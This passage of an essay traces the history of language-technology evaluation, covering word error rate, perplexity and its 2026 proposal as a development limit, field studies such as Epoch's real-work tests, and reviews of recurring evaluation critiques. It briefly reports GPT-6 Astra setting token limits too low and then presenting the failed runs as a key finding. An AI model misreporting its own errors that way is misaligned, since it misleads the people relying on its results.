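Search scores were also no longer rising much. At the cut-offs users would realistically reach, precision was 30–40%, and even intensive manual work on the queries raised it only to about 50%. Spärck Jones thought it was time to study what people were doing when they searched and why.

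Speech evaluations used the word error rate:

Word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

This is a sensible measure for dictation, but most speech systems use the transcript for something else. Suppose a caller tells a travel system "I would like to book a flight to Denver", and the system recognizes only "flight" and "Denver". It has missed seven of the nine words, an error rate of 78%, but can still ask for the date. Spärck Jones gives a similar example, in which a partly misheard conversation reaches the same result in the same number of turns as a perfectly transcribed one. She adds that errors in small words hardly matter for searching recordings, because search programs usually ignore those words. Once transcripts are fairly good, the search method affects the results far more than the remaining errors do.

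Translation lacked even a clear core, because judges had to decide whether a translation was acceptable, and acceptability depends on the translation's purpose.

Spärck Jones summed up her advice as "Don't look at the system, look at its role". Her examples show that a system's score can fail to reflect its usefulness. They don't show how often this happens, which would require measurements of real users.

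### Perplexity and word errors

Speech researchers did have one chance to compare a cheap score with results a step closer to use. A speech recogniser needs a language model to choose between words that sound alike, such as "their" and "there". The usual way to evaluate the language model was by perplexity, which measures how well it predicts a text that it has not seen:

Perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ log p(word) ]

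Here N is the number of words, and p(word) is the probability the model gave each word before seeing it. If a model gives the four words of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and calculating it does not require a speech recogniser.

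For *Evaluation Metrics for Language Models* (1998), Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld built over 30 language models and compared their perplexities with their word error rates. The two measures correlated very closely among n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it, as long as the models had learned from the same kind of text as the test. Perplexity predicted error rates less well when the comparison included other types of model. The researchers tried to design a better measure that also needed little computation, but concluded that none of their candidates predicted word errors accurately enough.

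Part of the reason is that perplexity depends only on the probability of the right word, while a recogniser has to choose between that word and its rivals. Suppose two words sound identical, so the recogniser picks whichever the language model prefers:

| | Probability of the right word | Probability of its rival | Perplexity on such words | Recogniser's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.04 | 0.03 | 25 | Right |
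| Model B | 0.10 | 0.12 | 10 | Wrong |

Model B has a much lower perplexity but gets every one of these words wrong.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) makes a related argument about current models. The more accurate of two models does not always get the better perplexity score, because perplexity heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose one model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and is always 99% confident, while another answers 85% correctly and is always 85% confident. The first has a perplexity of 1.60 and the second 1.53, so the less accurate model gets the better (lower) score. The second model could still be the right choice for a doctor who needs to know when to doubt an answer, but not for someone who only cares how many answers are correct.

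### A limit based on perplexity

Perplexity became a public issue in November 2026, when OpenAI proposed using it to help decide when developers should hold back. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from pre-training, in which it learns to predict text, and that later training mostly harnesses that intelligence. He suggested that developers could agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He published the company's own figures as a first step.

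In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated how fast the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, had been falling. They used results from 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on unseen code from OpenAI. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

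But the same figures show how much perplexity can miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the company's progress in between came from later stages of training and from models that reason before answering. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers.

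Perplexities are also hard to compare between companies, because each company has its own way of dividing words into the tokens its models read. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 2.0 and 1.6, and their perplexities are 7.4 and 5.0. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would remove this particular difference. BLEU scores had a similar problem when papers split words differently. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's own chart may not correct for a change of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

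Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. But Kaplan thought a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game. Such a limit could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

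A company gaming a limit on pre-training perplexity would, unusually, try to make its model look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives a probability of zero to any text with a Z in it. Auditors would notice this trick at once, but they might find it harder to tell whether a company had changed its tokens or its training method for honest reasons.

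Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing. They expect that a third party could easily build a shared test, and that companies could later add rules for other kinds of training. Pachocki had himself listed comparison between companies and progress outside pre-training among the difficulties. The disagreement is therefore more about whether limiting one source of capability would do enough good than about what perplexity measures. The 1998 speech results support using perplexity to compare similar models, but give less reason to trust it when companies are changing how they train.

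### Scores and results at work

Measures that seem much closer to practical use than perplexity can also mislead. Braun (2026), in *Solving the Task but Not the Problem*, evaluated a program that helped a company's staff answer customers' emails. The program did well on the usual intrinsic measures, but Braun compared the company's key figures before and after it adopted the program and found no measurable improvement, including in the average time staff spent on an email.

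An accurate program saves little time if the step it automates is a small part of the job. If a support worker spends five minutes on an email, and ten seconds of that deciding which department it belongs to, a perfect sorting program saves about 3% of the worker's time. A before-and-after study can miss a real benefit, for example if the emails became harder in the same period.

AI-written reply suggestions seem to have helped in another customer-service setting. According to Harvard, workers who received them answered messages 22% faster and sent more messages. A language model also rated their messages higher for empathy, information and solutions. But faster replies do not necessarily make a conversation shorter. If each message took 22% less time and workers sent 28% more messages, the total time would be about the same. Customers might still be better off, but a manager who looked only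 at handling time would not see the improvement.

A controlled trial gives stronger evidence that AI can help, because it assigns access at random. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks typical of their jobs and offered a random half of them ChatGPT. Those offered it took 40% less time on average, and the quality of their work was 18% higher. The researchers chose the tasks, so the trial was closer to a laboratory study than Braun's. It also compared people with and without one chatbot, so it does not show that a chatbot with better benchmark scores would have helped more.

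Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, came closer to testing this by having models do its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October 2026 round tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders judged the results by the standards they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

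Epoch would have rejected or revised every output. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who received that report would have to find the mistake, rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusions, which could take longer than doing the work from the start. A system that meets 65% of the requirements may therefore save much less than 65% of the time.

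In November Epoch tested the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were roughly tied at the top of its index of many benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither met the employee standard, and that Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. The index would not have helped someone choose between them for Epoch's work.

Eleven tasks leave a lot of room for chance. If the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the average gap would be 9 points, and a 17-point lead would not be significant. Another employer might also prefer the other model. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, although they considered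 it bad at software engineering. Realistic tasks do not show which model is more useful in general, because people need different things.

### The case for laboratory tests

Measuring how much a system helps its users also takes longer than running an intrinsic test, which a developer can repeat within a few hours of changing the code. Suppose support workers spend an average of five minutes on an email, with a standard deviation of four minutes, and a program saves them 15 seconds. To have an 80% chance of detecting the saving, researchers would need to time about 4,000 emails written without the program and 4,000 written with it. They would need more emails if the workers differed much in speed.

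Laboratory data takes a lot of work to create. The talk summarised in *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation* estimated that running TREC took about twelve people working full time. But other groups could reuse the questions and answers, and every new team's results added to the pool of judged documents. About twenty teams took part in the first round and fifty in the sixth. Spärck Jones wanted more attention to users but still thought the gains far outweighed the losses. By contrast, nobody can rerun the 1980s comparison with SQL, because the same office, staff and requests no longer exist.

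Field results are also harder to learn from. If handling time does not change, the program may be inaccurate, the staff may ignore it, or it may help with the wrong step. Only inaccuracy is straightforwardly the program's fault, and an intrinsic test can quickly rule it out. Braun's good intrinsic scores were useful in this way because they were evidence that the trouble lay somewhere other than accuracy.

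By the time a field study is finished, the system it tested may be out of date. Epoch published its results for Fable 5.1 in October and had to test Fable 5.2 in November. Epoch had already dropped one task, producing a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. It now partly automates making basic charts in its daily work.

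## Why do the same problems keep being rediscovered?

In 1994, Spärck Jones wanted evaluators to check whether a system with a higher score is more useful in practice. Epoch later checked this by giving models its own work to do. Complaints about test data, metrics, human raters and statistics have come back in much the same way.

### Forty years of complaints, counted

For their review, Dhar and colleagues searched for papers on evaluation and got about 5,000 results. They kept the 194 in which criticism of evaluation was central, then followed those papers' references to find more. Of the final 257, 192 came from the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, and 65 from machine learning more broadly. The 22 concerns fall into four groups:

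- Data (7 concerns), such as wrong labels, annotation artifacts and contamination.
- Metrics (7), such as whether a better score leads to better results in use.
- Hypothesis (6), which covers the claims a comparison can support, including significance tests and leaderboards.
- Reporting (2), which covers transparency and reproducibility.

The researchers read every paper, drew up the list of concerns and assigned most papers to a group. Two LLMs, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1, then picked the specific concerns for each paper. They gave identical answers for 217 papers (84.4%). GPT-6 Astra decided the other 40, and the researchers checked all 257. Agreement was easier to reach because the group had usually narrowed the choice already. For example, a paper in the reporting group had only two possible labels.

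The table shows how attention to four of the concerns changed:

| Concern | 1981–2021 (177 papers) | 2022–2024 (80 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | 3 (1.7%) | 12 (15.0%) |
| Metrics that favour some models | 1 (0.6%) | 6 (7.5%) |
| Human evaluation | 21 (11.9%) | 10 (12.5%) |
| Downstream validity (better results in use) | 15 (8.5%) | 2 (2.5%) |

Fisher's exact test, a significance test for small counts, gives a p-value below 0.001 for the rise in papers on reproducibility but about 0.10 for the fall in papers on downstream validity. The fall could easily be chance, especially as it is one of 22 comparisons. The rise is better supported, but it may be largely due to a few people. Anya Belz is an author of six of the eight recent papers that the review cites on reproducibility.

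Seven concerns have no paper at all from 2022 to 2024:

- annotation artifacts
- whether to test on natural text or on examples based on linguistic theory
- whether metrics capture linguistic properties such as meaning
- whether a metric suits the task
- whether results on one task support a broader claim
- whether a significance test is appropriate
- how to choose significance cutoffs and sample sizes

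Some of these gaps may mean nothing. A concern raised in a steady 2% of papers would be missing from a random sample of 80 about one time in five. The LLMs were also instructed to prefer a single label, so a paper on reproducibility that criticised the statistics in passing would probably be counted only under reproducibility.

Other gaps have more specific explanations. The review has no recent paper on significance tests, but its search seems to have missed Evan Miller's 2024 advice on error bars for LLM benchmarks. Complaints about meaning may now be expressed in different terms. Researchers now often ask whether a text is "faithful" to its source, and *Never Truly Out of Fashion* finds that the share of human evaluations mentioning this rose from 1.7% in 2015 to 29.8% in 2025. The debate over natural text and theory may have ended because few people now build language systems from linguistic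 theory.

Annotation artifacts have persisted. Gururangan and colleagues showed this kind of fault in 2018, and Reiter cites a 2026 study in which LLMs got very high benchmark scores without the input data, by picking up clues in the wording of the questions.

Dhar and colleagues also compared their list with the checklists that authors complete for ACL conferences and for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The ACL checklist covers 8 of the 22 concerns, and the NeurIPS checklist covers 6 of those 8. Two of the seven silent concerns, appropriate significance tests and claims that go beyond the task, are on both checklists. Researchers may write less about them because they have become routine requirements. However, the coverage can be partial. The ACL item counted under contamination discourages developers from tuning on test data but does not address test items in a model's training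 text.

The review counts when papers raised a concern, and does not trace whether they cited earlier ones. It is therefore good evidence of recurrence but not of rediscovery. There are at least four explanations for why the problems return, and they predict different things:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Forgetting | Researchers repeat old arguments without citing them, and do so more as they cite less old work |
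| Incentives | Researchers know about a fault but live with it, because fixing it costs more than it earns them |
| Trade-offs | Fixing one fault brings back another |
| New technology | Old faults return soon after a new kind of system arrives |

### Do researchers forget older work?

NLP researchers cite newer work than they used to. In *On Forgetting to Cite Older Papers*, Bollmann and Elliott (2020) examined 8,722 papers and found that the average age of a cited work fell from 7.69 years in 2013 to 5.53 in 2019. In *Forgotten Knowledge*, Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) examined about 71,500 papers and found that the share of citations to work at least ten years old peaked at about 30% in 2014 and dropped to about 17.5% in 2021.

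The falling share of references to older work can be misleading, because reference lists have grown. According to Singh and colleagues, they were about 42% longer in 2021 than in 2014. If a typical paper had 20 references in 2014 and 28 in 2021, about six would have been to older work in 2014 and about five in 2021. The number of older works cited therefore fell by only about a sixth, while their share fell by more than 40%. Bollmann and Elliott found that papers in 2019 cited about as many works aged 15 years or more as papers in 2010 did. Most of the extra references were to work up to three years old.

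However, those older citations went to a shrinking variety of papers. The two most cited in 2019 introduced BLEU and ROUGE, and none of the top ten was a critique of evaluation. This is not surprising, since tools usually attract more citations than critiques, but it means that a paper can cite plenty of old work and still ignore the old arguments about how to test systems.

Researchers disagree about whether NLP is unusual in citing older work less than it once did. *Citation Amnesia* compared 20 fields and found that citation of older work had fallen 12.8% from its peak in NLP, 5.5% in machine learning and 2.2% on average across the fields. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, blame the speed of AI research instead. They looked at about 300,000 papers and found that between 2013 and 2022 the average age of citations fell from 10.9 to 6.2 years in NLP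 and from 9.5 to 5.9 in computer vision, but rose from 13.0 to 14.2 in the study of algorithms.

Growth alone could produce much of this pattern. If a field's output doubles every two years, more than 80% of all its papers are less than five years old, so references picked at random would mostly be new. *Citation Amnesia* tried to correct for growth by dividing citation age by the logarithm of the number of papers, and still found a fall of 10.4% in NLP. This correction is unconvincing because if a field grew from 1,000 to 10,000 papers a year and its citation age stayed the same, the corrected figure would drop by 25%.

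For evaluation, the kind of work that researchers forget matters more. They can safely forget a parser that nobody uses, but the reasons for using a paired significance test have not changed since 1989.

The timing of some cases does not fit the explanation that researchers forget older work. Koehn proposed the bootstrap in 2004 without citing the work at MUC-3, at a time when the share of citations to older papers was rising. CheckList, which cited none of the old test suites, fits better because it appeared in 2020. Such individual cases are better evidence than averages, although even a citation does not show that someone read the work. In its final checks, ACL (2026) found more than 100 accepted papers that cited nonexistent works.

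### What gets a paper accepted

Researchers keep using methods whose faults they know, which forgetting cannot explain. Nearly all machine translation papers of the 2010s reported BLEU, long after its faults were widely known. In *NLG Evaluation 2025 vs 2015*, Reiter recalls a senior researcher who agreed that such metrics meant little but used them because they made it easier to publish papers and get grants.

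Conference records give some support to this anecdote. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 checklists authors had submitted to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. At the two conferences with reviewers' scores, papers with a link to their code scored 0.30 points higher for reproducibility, on a scale from 1 to 5, than papers without one, the largest difference for any checklist item. But conferences accepted papers with and without code at nearly the same rate, and only 46% of authors said they had provided code.

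Papers that collected new data had an acceptance rate 5.1 percentage points lower than the rest. Conferences also accepted 28.9% of the papers that neither shared their new data nor described how they had collected it. These are only correlations, and the papers with new data may have been weaker in other ways. Reviewers did not seem to punish careful reporting, since papers whose authors answered "yes" to more items were generally accepted more often. The exception was papers with "yes" to every item, whose authors may not have answered accurately.

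Research on evaluation can win recognition. CheckList won the best paper award at ACL 2020, and Mathur and colleagues' study of BLEU got an honourable mention. NeurIPS (2026) has separate reviewing guidelines for a track on evaluations and datasets. But Reiter complains that reviewers often care little whether an ordinary paper's data and metrics are sound, while authors feel pressure to publish a lot. If conferences reward critiques more than they reward following their advice, researchers are likely to keep making the same mistakes and publishing the same critiques.

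Reiter thinks that commercial pressure has grown since 2015, when companies had little influence on how academics evaluated text generation. By 2025 the big LLM companies had a lot of influence, and he strongly suspects them of promoting evaluations that make their systems look good. The private testing on Chatbot Arena shows how a company could benefit. But OpenAI published the faults of two coding benchmarks on which its own models had been scoring well.

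### Cheap, realistic or comparable

Even a well-read researcher with no need to publish could not design one test that is cheap, realistic and gives comparable results. Automatic scoring is cheap, and fixed items make results comparable. Real users make a test realistic, but they cost money and each asks for something slightly different. *Never Truly Out of Fashion* considers automatic metrics necessary for developers, even though human evaluation through real tasks remains the final authority.

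Reiter describes a study of health advice in which LLMs did well when they received a full description of the case, and also when another LLM played the patient. They did much worse with real people, who often explained their problem in a confused way. The simulated patient was cheaper and easier to reuse, but gave the wrong impression of how the system would work.

Solving one problem can bring back another, as with efforts to prevent contamination. In 2020 researchers typically published their test data, which made their experiments easier to repeat. By 2026 some kept it private so that models could not learn it. About half of the papers that used an LLM judge without any human evaluation relied on OpenAI's hosted models, which also makes their results harder to repeat.

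Trade-offs do not explain every fault, however. A researcher who uses an unpaired significance test where a paired one is needed saves almost no time, because both tests take seconds on the same results. Trade-offs can also become less severe, as happened when LLM judges made it cheaper to evaluate open-ended answers.

### The first large language models

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2023) compares the arrival of ChatGPT with a 2005 presentation by Franz Och, a translation researcher at Google. Och's system chose between possible translations using a language model trained on more than a trillion words. The model relied on counts of short word sequences rather than a neural network, and the system's accuracy rose by a similar amount each time the training text doubled. One of the paper's authors was there and remembers the audience realising that years of research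 had just lost their importance.

Statistical translation soon raised problems that would return with LLMs:

- Developers had learned in 2003 to train systems directly for a high BLEU score, and critics suspected that BLEU favoured systems that built translations out of phrases. Och himself called for a better metric, a "BLEU++".
- Researchers worried that systems produced fluent sentences at the expense of accurate ones, and later studies confirmed it. People who rate LLM output also tend to reward fluency over factual accuracy, and models trained on their ratings learn to do the same.
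- Organisers of translation competitions turned to human judges, but the judges' choices often did not add up to a consistent order. For example, they might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Developers now use similar comparisons to train and rank LLMs.

A new type of system can also undo an existing safeguard. Training on the web made it hard to keep test items out of the training data, and human references became less useful as programs wrote better. Hiring crowd workers used to guarantee a human opinion, but Reiter warns that some may now cheat by having an LLM do their ratings. As systems improve, their remaining mistakes also become subtler and harder for any evaluator to find.

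This explanation accounts well for contamination and for the recent interest in metrics that favour certain models. It accounts less well for the repeated critiques of statistical practice. Researchers have given much the same advice about paired comparisons since 1989, and that advice remained valid as systems changed.

Saphra and colleagues accept that history does not always repeat itself, and anyone arguing that it does will naturally pick the closest parallels. Some of the history they describe is also encouraging. Google and other companies with large systems dominated translation into English for several years, but in 2013 an academic group won convincingly on modest hardware by using more efficient software.

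### Which critiques changed practice?

The biggest change is that researchers now evaluate their systems at all, which takes real work. This is not what we would expect if incentives and effort matter as much as memory, because critics should then have had most success where their advice was easy to follow. None of the 25 papers at the main text-generation conference in 1990 had a structured, quantitative test of a hypothesis, according to Reiter, but by 2026 papers in the field were expected to have one. *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, which searched 24,291 papers for keywords, finds that between 38% and 83% of papers in each five-year period before 1990 reported no evaluation. After 2005 the share fell below 20%. Some of the credit belongs to funders, who had made shared tasks a condition of much of the early funding.

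Human evaluation has also remained more common than many people expected. Each year since 2018, between 34% and 42% of papers have used it, despite cheaper alternatives. The share of papers combining it with automatic metrics rose from under 10% before 2000 to over 30% in 2020–2025, when about 55% still used automatic metrics alone.

Human evaluation has changed less than Reiter would like. He recommends asking experts to mark specific mistakes, and the share of human evaluations that marked errors in the text rose from 3.7% to 8.0% between 2015 and 2025. Simple rating scales, an easier method, spread further over the same period, from 13.8% to 28.7%, although Reiter thinks they work less well for the subtle problems in fluent LLM text.

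LLM judges are spreading before researchers have settled how to check them, much as BLEU did. *Never Truly Out of Fashion* counts 19 papers that used LLM judges in 2023 and 224 in 2025, and finds that 38.6% of the papers using them report no human evaluation. The totals are probably too low. The keywords were chosen to avoid false matches, and Yang, Feldhus and colleagues found LLM judges to be more common.

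Comparing 2025 with 2015, Reiter sees clear improvement in both automatic and human evaluation. But progress on replication was disappointing, and studies of real-world impact remained very rare. Replications and impact studies take a lot of time and seldom help the people who do them.

Checklists take little effort, and one of them came directly from a critique. ACL Rolling Review, which manages peer review for the ACL's conferences, says its checklist is based partly on the one in *Show Your Work*, the 2019 paper by Dodge and colleagues on unequal tuning. Magnusson and colleagues compared authors' checklist answers from 2020 and 2021 with a sample of 50 papers from 2018. They found that reporting had increased on 8 of 10 items but then hardly changed from one conference to the next.

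Part of that increase may not be real. Researchers got the 2018 figures by reading the papers themselves, whereas the later figures came from authors describing their own work. At NeurIPS in 2019, 38.8% of submissions claimed to provide code, but a reviewer confirmed this for only 27.7%. Magnusson and colleagues therefore recommended making the checklist answers public. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that EMNLP, one of the ACL's largest conferences, would publish them, and that the ACL's later conferences would follow. Readers can now check a "yes" against the paper.
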